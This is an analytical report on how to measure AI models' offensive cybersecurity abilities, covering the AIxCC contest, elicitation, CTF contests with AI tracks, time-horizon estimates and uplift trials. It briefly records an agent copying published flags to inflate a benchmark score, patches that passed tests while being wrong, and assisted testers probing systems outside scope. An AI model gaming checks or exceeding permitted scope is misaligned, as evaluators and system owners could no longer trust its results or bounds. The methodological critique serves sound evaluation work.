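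The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't, 14 of them in Java. Many of these required input in a complicated format, or input that passed a series of checks before reaching the flaw. Random changes rarely produce such input, whereas a model can read the code and work out what it expects. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to language models, partly because one team added only models to ordinary fuzzing and still found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed. I think they are right, but the comparison is between one fuzzer and seven systems combined, and 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the organisers had shown the system which code had changed.

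By subtraction, the seven systems missed nine flaws, two of which the fuzzer had found. The fuzzer had an advantage, because the researchers had pointed it at the right places and kept it running. Still, the fuzzer's result is the most useful number in the analysis, and getting it took 8,906 processor hours, a small expense compared with the contest itself. A commissioner should run a baseline like this before the event, while there is still time to replace flaws that are too easy.

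### When a low score means that the system had stopped

Team Atlanta wrote that the contest demanded "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth, although both had been competitive until then. Most of Team Atlanta's lead came from the later phases, when its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then ran out of resources.

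Smaller failures affected individual challenges. Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every Java challenge based on Apache POI. Wireshark was so large that building it could fill a system's disk. One flaw caused a crash only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems tested each proof only once and so discarded correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. They include organisers and members of competing teams, including the winning team, so they had unusually good access to the evidence but also a stake in how the contest looked. The logs support this conclusion, and members of the winning team gain nothing by saying that rivals' crashes helped their team.

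A system that scores zero on a flaw may have looked for it and failed, or may not have been running. Only a failed search is evidence about capability, and AIxCC's records often don't show which happened, because teams chose which logs to upload and didn't have to keep them in order. Organisers can avoid much of this problem by requiring each system to send a regular signal that it is working, and by publishing a second score that counts only the challenges during which it was working. The Java results come closest to such a score in this contest, because the organisers released nearly all of the Java flaws in the first two phases. Theori earned the most points for discovering Java flaws.

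### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

Repairing a flaw is harder to score than finding one. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working proof of each planted flaw. They checked by hand the patches that had passed every automatic test and found that 20 of 53 were wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the software did in ways the tests did not cover. The checking took two person-weeks, and the model use cost about $340.

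The contest systems mostly did better than these agents, but they also submitted wrong patches. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a later review of 630 AI-written patches, 20–40% of which were wrong despite passing all the automatic checks. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*) tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious and complex vulnerabilities and found that both had a low rate of complete repairs.

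If language models make it easier both to find flaws and to write repairs, defenders should worry that proven flaws could accumulate faster than trustworthy repairs. A computer can check a crash in seconds, but someone who knows the software has to check a repair.

### From the contest to software in use

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. The teams found the 83 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier during this phase, and DARPA paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

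The teams have continued their work since the contest. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects. Some of these may be among the 83, so the figures shouldn't be added together. I would give the 43 confirmed vulnerabilities more weight than any count from the contest, because the software's maintainers agreed they were real.

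This work is the best evidence that the contest measured something useful, but the systems needed changes first. Diecks writes that many of them were hard to reuse because they depended on the contest's infrastructure. Team Atlanta's follow-on project, OSS-CRS, provides a common way to run them elsewhere. The teams also had to produce reports that people could read and handle a wider range of inputs than the contest supplied.

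### What the contest left out about attack

AIxCC measured the discovery of flaws more precisely than the British hackathons did, but it did not test whether systems could go beyond triggering a crash to exploiting the flaw. Teams had no reason to build an exploit, unlike in the earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which made its machines attack one another.

The organisers also supplied the entry points. An attacker has to work out, without that help, how outside data reaches the weak code and whether anything blocks it on the way. Five extra challenges in the final came without entry points, but DARPA did not score them.

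Some serious flaws don't cause a crash. The British teams found ways to get past a login, and a program that lets in the wrong person often keeps running normally. A contest scored by crashes will miss this kind of flaw unless the organisers build a detector for it. AIxCC was also limited to C and Java and gave every system the source code, so its results are weak evidence about attacks on software whose code is private.

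Other features of the contest probably made the systems look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. The systems had six or 12 hours for each challenge, and their builders put much of their effort into patches, which earned three times as many points as proofs. They used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which are now well out of date. An attacker could also restart a crashed system, but the rules did not let Trail of Bits or Theori do that, so their missing points from the later phases are not evidence that their systems could not have found the flaws.

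## Opening the contest to outside teams to find a model's best performance

A test shows what a model did with one harness and one budget, and the same model may do far better with others. The AIxCC systems that stopped partway through the final are an extreme example. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task, which includes choosing its tools and instructions and deciding how many attempts it gets. An evaluator who does too little of this under-elicits the model, and may report that it lacks an ability that an attacker could bring out in a few weeks.

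### Why a low score is weak evidence

A score is a lower limit on what a model can do, and may be far below its best performance. An agent that solves a fresh challenge by itself shows that the model can solve it, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a different set-up.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples of teams greatly improving on earlier test scores. When Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, it reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption. Project Zero, a security team at Google, then modified the agent and scored 100% and 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a collection of beginner-level challenges, GPT-4o had scored up to 40%. Staff at Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92% with the same model after five weeks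 of elicitation.

Palisade produced the InterCode-CTF improvement itself and later proposed a remedy that the result supports. Part of the improvement may also come from more generous counting. Shapira (2026) notes in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that Palisade's best result on the benchmark, 95%, allowed five attempts at each task and covered only the 85 usable tasks. But an attacker can also try five times, so the higher figure is still the better guide to danger.

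Some ways of getting better performance from a model take no skill, such as giving it more tokens. AISI compared seven models on its cyber ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If an evaluator stops at 10 million tokens to save money, the score partly reflects that limit.

Better elicitation is also hard to separate from better models after the fact. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described a set of private challenges on which the best models had scored near zero until the middle of the year. By late autumn they were solving about 60% of the hardest ones. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, credited better reasoning, better training data and changes to the harness. Because these changed together, nobody can say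 how much of the earlier failure was due to the harness.

More effort can also produce a score that is too high. Shapira describes a project, CTFusion, in which an agent's score on a public benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1% when researchers gave it web search. The logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying a published flag. The project's agents averaged 14.4% on the public benchmark but 6.3% on new challenges in live contests. When a score jumps, a commissioner should ask to see how the agent got its answers.

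### Two contests in March 2025

Palisade stopped relying on one evaluator and had outside teams compete for prizes by getting the best performance they could out of models. Suppose any one team has a 30% chance of finding a set-up that works on a certain kind of task. If six teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Real teams are not fully independent, because many use the same models and public tools, so the true gain is smaller.

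Palisade tested the idea by adding AI tracks, with $7,500 in total prize money, to two CTFs run with Hack The Box, a company that organises hacking exercises. For the first, called AI vs. Humans, Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking tools, three researchers and two leading AI laboratories. None of the start-ups accepted, and most didn't reply. One researcher and one laboratory accepted, and another start-up and three individuals volunteered without an invitation. Six AI teams competed, including Palisade, which entered two agents.

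The contest ran for 48 hours from 14 March and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade chose these subjects so agents could do all the work on their own computers. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. As mentioned earlier, speed decided the order of the top AI teams.

A week later, Palisade invited the same teams to Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual contest with 62 challenges on a wider range of subjects. Only one outside team took part, the makers of an agent called CAI. Palisade entered three agents of its own.

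| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved out of 20 | Place | Cyber Apocalypse: solved out of 62 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20th | 20 | 859th |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 21st | 5 | 2,496th |
| FCT | 19 | 30th | did not enter | |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33rd | did not enter | |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34th | did not enter | |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65th | did not enter | |
| Palisade, React&Plan | 14 | 66th | 2 | 3,199th |
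| Palisade, Aider | did not enter | | 3 | 2,953rd |

Palisade's Claude Code agent fell from 21st place to 2,496th in a week. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't built its harness to do that. That left about 21 challenges the agent could attempt, and it solved five. The result was a clear case of the under-elicitation Palisade had warned about. Without CAI in the contest, a reader might have taken five out of 62 as the limit of what AI could do.

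### What the entrants could and couldn't show

The first contest was too easy. Palisade wanted AI to solve about half the challenges, and set the difficulty by testing its React&Plan agent on older ones. In the contest, React&Plan solved 70% of the challenges and the best agents solved 95%. An organiser who sets the difficulty with a single in-house agent is relying on the kind of evidence that the open contest was meant to replace.

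Because so many agents reached 19 flags, the contest also couldn't show whether extra work on a harness was worthwhile. CAI's makers had put in about 500 hours and imperturbable's maker 17, yet both agents got the same number of flags. CAI did much better than Palisade's agents in the larger contest, but imperturbable didn't take part, so the two can't be compared there.

The absence of the nine start-ups matters more. Petrov and Volkov had expected them to want the publicity, and suggest that they either already had customers or preferred to prove themselves through bug bounties. A team that had spent 500 hours on its agent and won all the prize money would have earned $15 an hour, so the money was unlikely to change their minds. Criminals and intelligence agencies have even stronger reasons to keep a good tool private. An open contest gives a better lower limit on what models can do than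 one evaluator can, but the best system may not be entered.

Still, $7,500 was a small price for learning that several people outside the big laboratories could already get 19 out of 20. Petrov and Volkov point out that organisers hold hundreds of CTFs every year, and argue that modest funding for AI tracks would turn many of them into regular tests of AI.

### Top 5% of whom?

Thousands of people sign up for CTFs and never solve anything, so an agent's ranking depends heavily on which teams the organisers count. Of the 403 teams registered for AI vs. Humans, 158 solved at least one challenge. In Cyber Apocalypse, 3,994 of 8,129 teams did.

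| Agent and contest | Place | Position among registered teams | Position among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | top 5% | top 13% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | top 11% | top 22% |
| Palisade React&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 3,199th | top 39% | top 80% |

Ranking a model against all registered teams can be misleading. React&Plan solved two of 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 61% of registered teams, most of which had solved nothing. It beat only about 20% of the teams that had solved at least one challenge.

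The smaller denominator is also slightly off, because it leaves out teams that tried hard and failed, so the fair figure is somewhere between the two. Organisers can get closer to it by counting every team that opened at least one challenge, which contest platforms can usually record. They should also publish the number of challenges solved, which doesn't depend on who else signed up.

### How long a task can a model complete?

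Petrov and Volkov also used the results to estimate a time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a person would take. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect tasks of different lengths and find out how long people take to do each.
2. Have the model attempt them all, and record which ones it completes.
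3. Fit a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of five lengths. It completes nine of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, seven of the 30-minute tasks, five of the one-hour tasks, three of the two-hour tasks and one of the four-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is one hour. Its 80% time horizon, calculated from the same results, is a little over 20 minutes.

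The model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. A model with a one-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, so Petrov and Volkov's claim that agents could "reliably" solve such challenges is too strong.

Petrov and Volkov's estimate from the Cyber Apocalypse results was about one hour. They measured human time from when the median participant first opened a challenge to when they submitted the flag. That period may include meals, sleep and work on other challenges, which would make the tasks look longer and the agents more capable. But only people who solved a challenge have a finishing time, so the hardest challenges look quicker than they would be for an ordinary player. When Petrov and Volkov counted different shares of the top human teams as experts, the estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude.

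A few months later, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the horizon of the best models in June at six minutes, a tenth of Palisade's figure. The estimate was lower because Peters gave the models a single attempt at each task and measured human time differently. He anchored many of his estimates to Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and the first team is much faster than the median one. In the discussion of *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that this choice could have lowered his results considerably.

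The one-hour figure is now out of date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that estimates a horizon of about three hours for two models from early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is a larger increase than eight months of progress would bring at the study's estimated pace of one doubling every 5.7 months.

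AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the stricter 80% threshold, so its figures aren't directly comparable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

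AISI therefore has to limit the models to measure a time horizon. This is a reasonable way to follow a trend, because every model works under the same limit, but a poor way to estimate what an attacker could do. Anyone quoting a time horizon should give the success rate, the token budget and the kind of people the human times came from, because changing any of these can change the result by more than a new generation of models would.

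### When every strong team finishes

In 2025, a leading model could still fail at the more difficult CTFs. Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier that April, and it solved nothing in either. In June, in an invitation-only contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more in two days.

By spring 2026, easy and medium contests had largely stopped separating the top teams. At BSidesSF, a long-running contest in San Francisco, Shapira reports that 16 of 688 teams solved all 52 challenges. In 2025 only the winner came close. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player's account, says that the top ten teams had fully automated their play and that agents solved most challenges within minutes of their release. The player came fifth in 2025 competing alone, and estimates that the same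 performance without a model would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

The best long-term record comes from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for students and other learners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares six years of its results. In 2025, 1,500 points separated first place from fiftieth. In 2026, the top 50 teams all had the same perfect score. The median time before someone solved a hard challenge fell to five minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years.

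The platform can't see which tools people use on their own computers, so Kearns and colleagues had to infer that AI was responsible. They considered whether the challenges had become easier, the answers had leaked or stronger competitors had entered. A leak usually produces a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened. Their claim that the difficulty was unchanged is less certain because it rests on the organisers' own judgement. But BSidesSF changed in the same way in the same year, and it is unlikely that both contests became easier at once.

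Agents took longer to become competitive at harder contests. Include Security wrote that agents still couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON or at hxp, another difficult contest, though they could apparently handle hxp's cryptography by December 2025. That assessment predates GPT-5.5 and the stronger models released since. Kabir (2026), who played for a leading international team until the end of 2025, adds in *The CTF scene is dead* that few people reach the hardest finals, because they first have to get through easier qualifying rounds that agents can now win. Kabir also thinks that open online contests increasingly measure who can afford to run the most agents.

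### What organisers changed

Most CTF organisers want to preserve a contest between people. Their experiments are also useful to a commissioner, because a comparison with human teams is worthless if those teams are secretly using models.

In 2026, the university contest RITSEC banned teams from using models to solve challenges. Organisers tried to enforce this by looking for flags that a model had obviously guessed and by asking teams they suspected to explain their solutions. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026), who led the design of the challenges, reports that the organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. They mostly checked the top of the scoreboard, so the number of rule-breakers was probably higher. Of the 50 top-ranked teams in the world, 36 played, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. An online contest that doesn't police its entrants can therefore no longer provide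 a human baseline, at least near the top of the scoreboard.

sylvie also believes that employees of two AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai, ran two of the banned teams. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards. A laboratory that wants to test a model at someone else's contest should ask first, and Palisade's separate AI tracks are an obvious way to arrange it.

Other organisers relied on trust. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids all use of language models but says the organisers won't enforce the rule, because players use their own computers. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of models and gave them a separate scoreboard with no prizes, so they had little reason to lie.

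Holding the contest in person makes supervision easier. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (uzyn, 2026) describes a final in which 50 people had six hours to solve five challenges that the organisers had designed to resist the latest models. An in-person contest costs more per player, but 50 people under observation make a much better baseline than thousands of anonymous accounts.

Some organisers changed the scoring instead. KalmarCTF and LakeCTF made the hardest challenges worth far more points than the easy ones, so a single one could decide the contest. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, expects this to work only until models can solve the hardest ones too. He argues that the underlying problem is scoring each challenge as solved or unsolved, which caps every score. His company, OtterSec, set aside $100,000 for contests that measure how well a team does relative to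 others. In one he ran in June, teams competed against each other inside a video game, so there was always room to do better. He admits it isn't clear how to apply the idea to most kinds of security challenge.

### Contests built for agents

A commissioner who only wants to know what models can do can allow AI in the contest. The University of California, Berkeley took this approach in *AgentCTF × AgentXploit*, a 2026 contest in which every entrant was an agent. The tasks were N-days in more than 20 AI and web frameworks. Each agent had 15 minutes and $10 of model use per task. Teams could practise on ten public tasks, and the organisers then ran every entry on those ten and ten hidden ones.

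Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) gives each leading team's average on the public tasks and on all 20. The average on the hidden tasks is twice the overall average minus the public average.

| Team | Official place | All 20 tasks | Public tasks | Hidden tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 1st | 4.35 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Lyraix AI | 2nd | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 3rd | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
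| SafeAI | 4th | 3.65 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Hestia | 5th | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Lyraix AI would have beaten CyberForge if only the hidden tasks had counted. DeoGaze had the best public score of the five, but its score on the hidden tasks was more than a third lower. Some teams had probably fitted their agents to the practice tasks, though some of the difference may be luck, since each set had ten tasks, or the hidden set may have been harder. An organiser who wants to know how agents will do on new software should rank them by the hidden tasks only.

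Running the entries centrally also stops teams from getting human help during the test or spending more than their rivals. But teams must hand their agents over to the organisers, which would put off the kind of company that turned down Palisade. The small budget has the same drawback as AISI's token limit, since an attacker with a valuable target would spend more than $10.

Challenges on real software can still distinguish strong models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Kovacs reported a similar problem with AISI's hardest cyber range. Irregular also set 226 challenges on current software and devices without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of these, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

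Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and only 30% of the "medium" ones. This suggests that people are not very good at predicting what a model will find difficult, so organisers should test their challenges on several strong agents before assigning points. Only one evaluator ran this test, so another team might be able to get GPT-6 Astra to solve some of the 140 challenges it failed.

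## Separating the model's contribution from that of people and tools

A team's score at a hackathon reflects the model, the harness and the people. A strong player may get a good result from a mediocre model, and a good harness can make a careless player look skilled. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that you can't tell from the final flags whether a success came from the model, from human steering or from the way the two divided the work.

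Cyber Security Awareness Week, a student-run event, included a contest for teams using language models. Teams had to submit their conversation logs or a record of their agent's actions, and a correct flag earned nothing if these didn't show how the team had found it. In 2025, solving challenges counted for only 30% of the marks and creativity for 50%, so a team's total was a poor measure of what its model could do.

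Logs show who did what, but not what the same people would have managed without the model. Uplift is how much better people perform with a model than without it. If testers find four flaws in a day by themselves and six with a model, the uplift is two flaws, or 50%.

### The comparisons an organiser needs

Measuring uplift takes two groups. Working out where it comes from takes more:

| Compare | With | The difference shows |
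|---|---|---|
| People with a model | People without one | Uplift |
| People with a model | The same agent working alone | What the people add |
| A model in one harness | The same model in another | The effect of the harness |
| One model | Another model in the same harness | The effect of the model |

Every group needs the same tasks, time and scoring. The organisers also have to assign the model at random, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. With only a few dozen people, chance could still put most of the best hackers in one group. The organisers can avoid this by pairing people of similar experience and tossing a coin to decide who in each pair gets the model.

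A small hackathon could instead have every team search half the repositories with a model and half without, in a random order. Each team then serves as its own comparison, although people learn and get tired during the event. In either design, someone has to make sure that participants assigned to work without AI don't use it.

### NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF held in November 2025, included far more teams than the randomised studies, but the teams chose whether to compete as AI-assisted or human-only. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, an account by the organiser, Hack The Box, covers 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. People supervised the agents on the AI-assisted teams.

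| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate as a multiple of the human-only rate |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

One human-only team solved all 36 challenges. The best AI-assisted team solved 32, and three challenges defeated every AI-assisted team.

The 3.2-fold advantage depends heavily on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. A challenge solved by 5% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human-only teams therefore counts as a fivefold advantage, though few teams in either group solved it. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7, because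 54% of human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about 27% of AI-assisted teams. Much of the headline advantage therefore comes from the many human-only teams that attempted challenges but solved none.

Self-selection could produce a gap like this even if AI helped nobody. Suppose that keen teams solve 30% of the challenges and casual teams 10%, with or without AI. If 85% of the AI-assisted teams are keen but only 30% of the human-only teams are, the two groups average 27% and 16%, which are the averages Hack The Box published. The AI-assisted teams were probably keener, since connecting an agent to a contest takes some work.

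AI almost certainly helped some of the teams, but NeuroGrid's results don't show how much. The narrower gap between the top AI-assisted and human-only teams doesn't settle the question, because it has several possible explanations. If self-selection caused the gap, it would shrink at the top because comparing the best teams in each group leaves out most of the casual ones. It would also shrink if good players need less help, or because no group can solve more than 1.67 times as many challenges as a group that solves 60% of them. The top 5% is also a small sample. If the company took the top 5% of each group, it compared six AI-assisted teams with about 48 human-only ones.

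Whether AI-assisted teams were faster depends on how speed is calculated. Hack The Box compared median times across all teams that solved something and reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be right, because a few very slow solutions can raise an average without moving the median. Among the top 5%, the AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast.

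Hack The Box sells training for security staff and testing for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that employers should invest in people who can direct agents. It calls the comparison "controlled" but describes no random assignment. The figures may still be correct, but a commissioner should not treat the 3.2 figure as a measurement of uplift.

### The Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

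The company's next large event shows more directly that AI users are not a typical sample. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark and 33 of the top 100 had registered an AI agent, so only 16 of the next 75 teams had one. The rankings don't show whether agents help teams win or strong teams are more likely to use them.

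The 93 agent accounts belonged to 54 teams, and only 46 of the accounts were active. Together they submitted 4.2% of the flags. This share may understate the models' contribution because it is based only on which account submitted each flag. A person may have submitted a flag that an agent found, or used a model without registering it.

The median solution came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours into it in 2026. The number of teams that completed every challenge rose from two to 15. AI may have caused much of this change, but the challenges, the players and their preparation changed too, and Help Net Security reports that the data can't separate these causes. An organiser who wants to track how much AI helps over time needs a group without AI each year.

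### A randomised trial with experienced testers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and gave one person in each pair, chosen at random, access to a model. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical copy of a practice network, in which only the outermost zone was open to outsiders.

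The assisted testers used Claude Code, a coding agent, with a DeepSeek model. The other testers could not use any language model. The researchers recorded everyone's screens, and experts scored the severity of each confirmed finding from one to eight points. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

| | People without a model | People with a model | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
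| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | |
| Mean confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with findings inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The assisted tester scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model had made no difference, each pair would have been a coin toss, and a result at least this lopsided would happen only about four times in 10,000. This is strong evidence that the model helped, at least for these testers on this network.

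The size of the uplift depends on which average is used. With a model, the mean score was about 2.5 times as high and the median more than four times as high. The increase in the mean was smaller because a few excellent testers, including the one with the highest score overall, raised the unaided group's mean.

The agent working alone scored more than the average assisted tester, so it is hard to tell from the scores what people added. Yu and colleagues argue that people helped the agent get deeper, because 13 of the 20 assisted testers reached the internal network and the agent alone did not. They may be right, but the agent ran alone only once, and an agent exactly as good as the assisted testers would fail about a third of the time. Twenty runs of the agent would have made the comparison fair and cost little, since model use came to roughly 5% of the $150 that each participant received.

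The logs are better evidence that people mattered. When one tester's agent concluded that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it later got in. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. The researchers counted 1,131 human interventions, and the agent changed what it was pursuing after about a third of them.

Using a model also made the testers' approaches more alike. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two unaided testers used a route that none of the assisted testers managed. The unaided group also made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. Anyone commissioning a test to find as many flaws as possible should therefore have a few good testers work without a model.

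The additional findings came with extra work and risk. Assisted testers submitted 411 possible findings, and the experts rejected about a quarter of them. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers also tested systems outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the unaided testers.

### A trial with less skilled people

Most of those testers had years of practice or at least a record of independent work, so the trial can't show how much a model would help a beginner. AISI commissioned a separate randomised trial from the research organisation RAND to test how much AI access helps lower-skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people attempted security challenges in the trial between September 2025 and January 2026.

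The uplift was not statistically significant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges.

A challenge that almost nobody in either group can solve can't reveal a difference between the groups, so this result doesn't show that the uplift was zero. A trial with beginners needs plenty of tasks that some of them could finish. The result is still useful evidence that access to 2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into capable attackers.

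The trial was soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues went on to compare AI agents with people, and found that AI available in April 2026, only three months after the trial ended, had made offensive abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Recruiting 157 people takes time, and models now improve faster than anyone can repeat such a trial. Organisers can partly solve this by keeping the tasks private and saving the human results, so that they can test each new agent on the same tasks and compare it with those results.

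### The reporter who found a flaw in six hours

In November 2026, a journalist with no coding experience published *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a diary of his first hunt. He describes using two free models to find a flaw in an add-on for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. More than 40,000 sites had installed the add-on. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into making changes the user didn't intend.

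The case is well documented. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it was added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The case shows that someone who can't code can find a real flaw in software that people use, without spending money on models.

But it can't show how often this happens. If 100 reporters had tried and 99 had found nothing, readers would probably have seen the same article. Otto also covers security for a living, so he knew that flaws need reporting and had some idea of where to start. And he had no search without AI to compare against, though it is hard to imagine him getting far in six hours.

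He infers that thousands of other people must be discovering they can do the same. That may be true, but one success isn't evidence of how many people are discovering this.

Otto's story is compatible with the null result in the RAND trial. Participants in that trial used older models and had to attempt the challenges they were given. Otto could look for an easy target, and a model helped him choose a kind of software in which flaws are common. Many attackers can also choose their targets. A hackathon that assigns each team a repository won't measure this advantage, so an organiser who wants to know what beginners could do should let some of them choose from a large set of targets.

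### What people did with the assistant in the campus contest

The campus study by Tang and colleagues had no baseline for measuring uplift because everyone in it could use AI. It is useful for showing how people work with a model under pressure. The researchers gave the 41 participants a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models, and analysed all 2,299 messages from the 38 participants who used it during the contest.

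Before the contest, 61% of participants expected to refine answers together with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. Participants almost never rejected a suggested command, and they typically ran it and sent back the result within 23 seconds. Some of the weakest teams kept asking the assistant to solve the same challenge from scratch, which worked only 13% of the time.

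Participants with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. However, they measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. The evidence is weakened because anyone who scored high had also had a lot of practice at security challenges.

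The researchers also ran 12 autonomous agents on the same challenges. The one that would have placed second ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. Participants had access to the same models through the assistant, so a better model can't explain why the agent beat almost every team. The agent did have better tools and up to three attempts at each challenge. It also wrote its own instructions, a task many participants did badly.

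Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and occasionally stepping in. They solved two more, and the new total of 5,700 points would have won the contest. In one of the two, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to open a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. The person told it to stop, and later supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. Part of the apparent human contribution therefore made up for problems in the harness, and a better harness might have made it unnecessary.

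### Does the model matter more than how people use it?

GC3 concluded from the British hackathons that the model matters less than how people use it. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model sets the ceiling and that good tools can't make up for a weak one. Their 12 agents are the best place to start, because they tested three models in each of four harnesses. The table gives the number of challenges that each combination solved, out of 17:

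| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 | 7.3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Average | 8.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 | |

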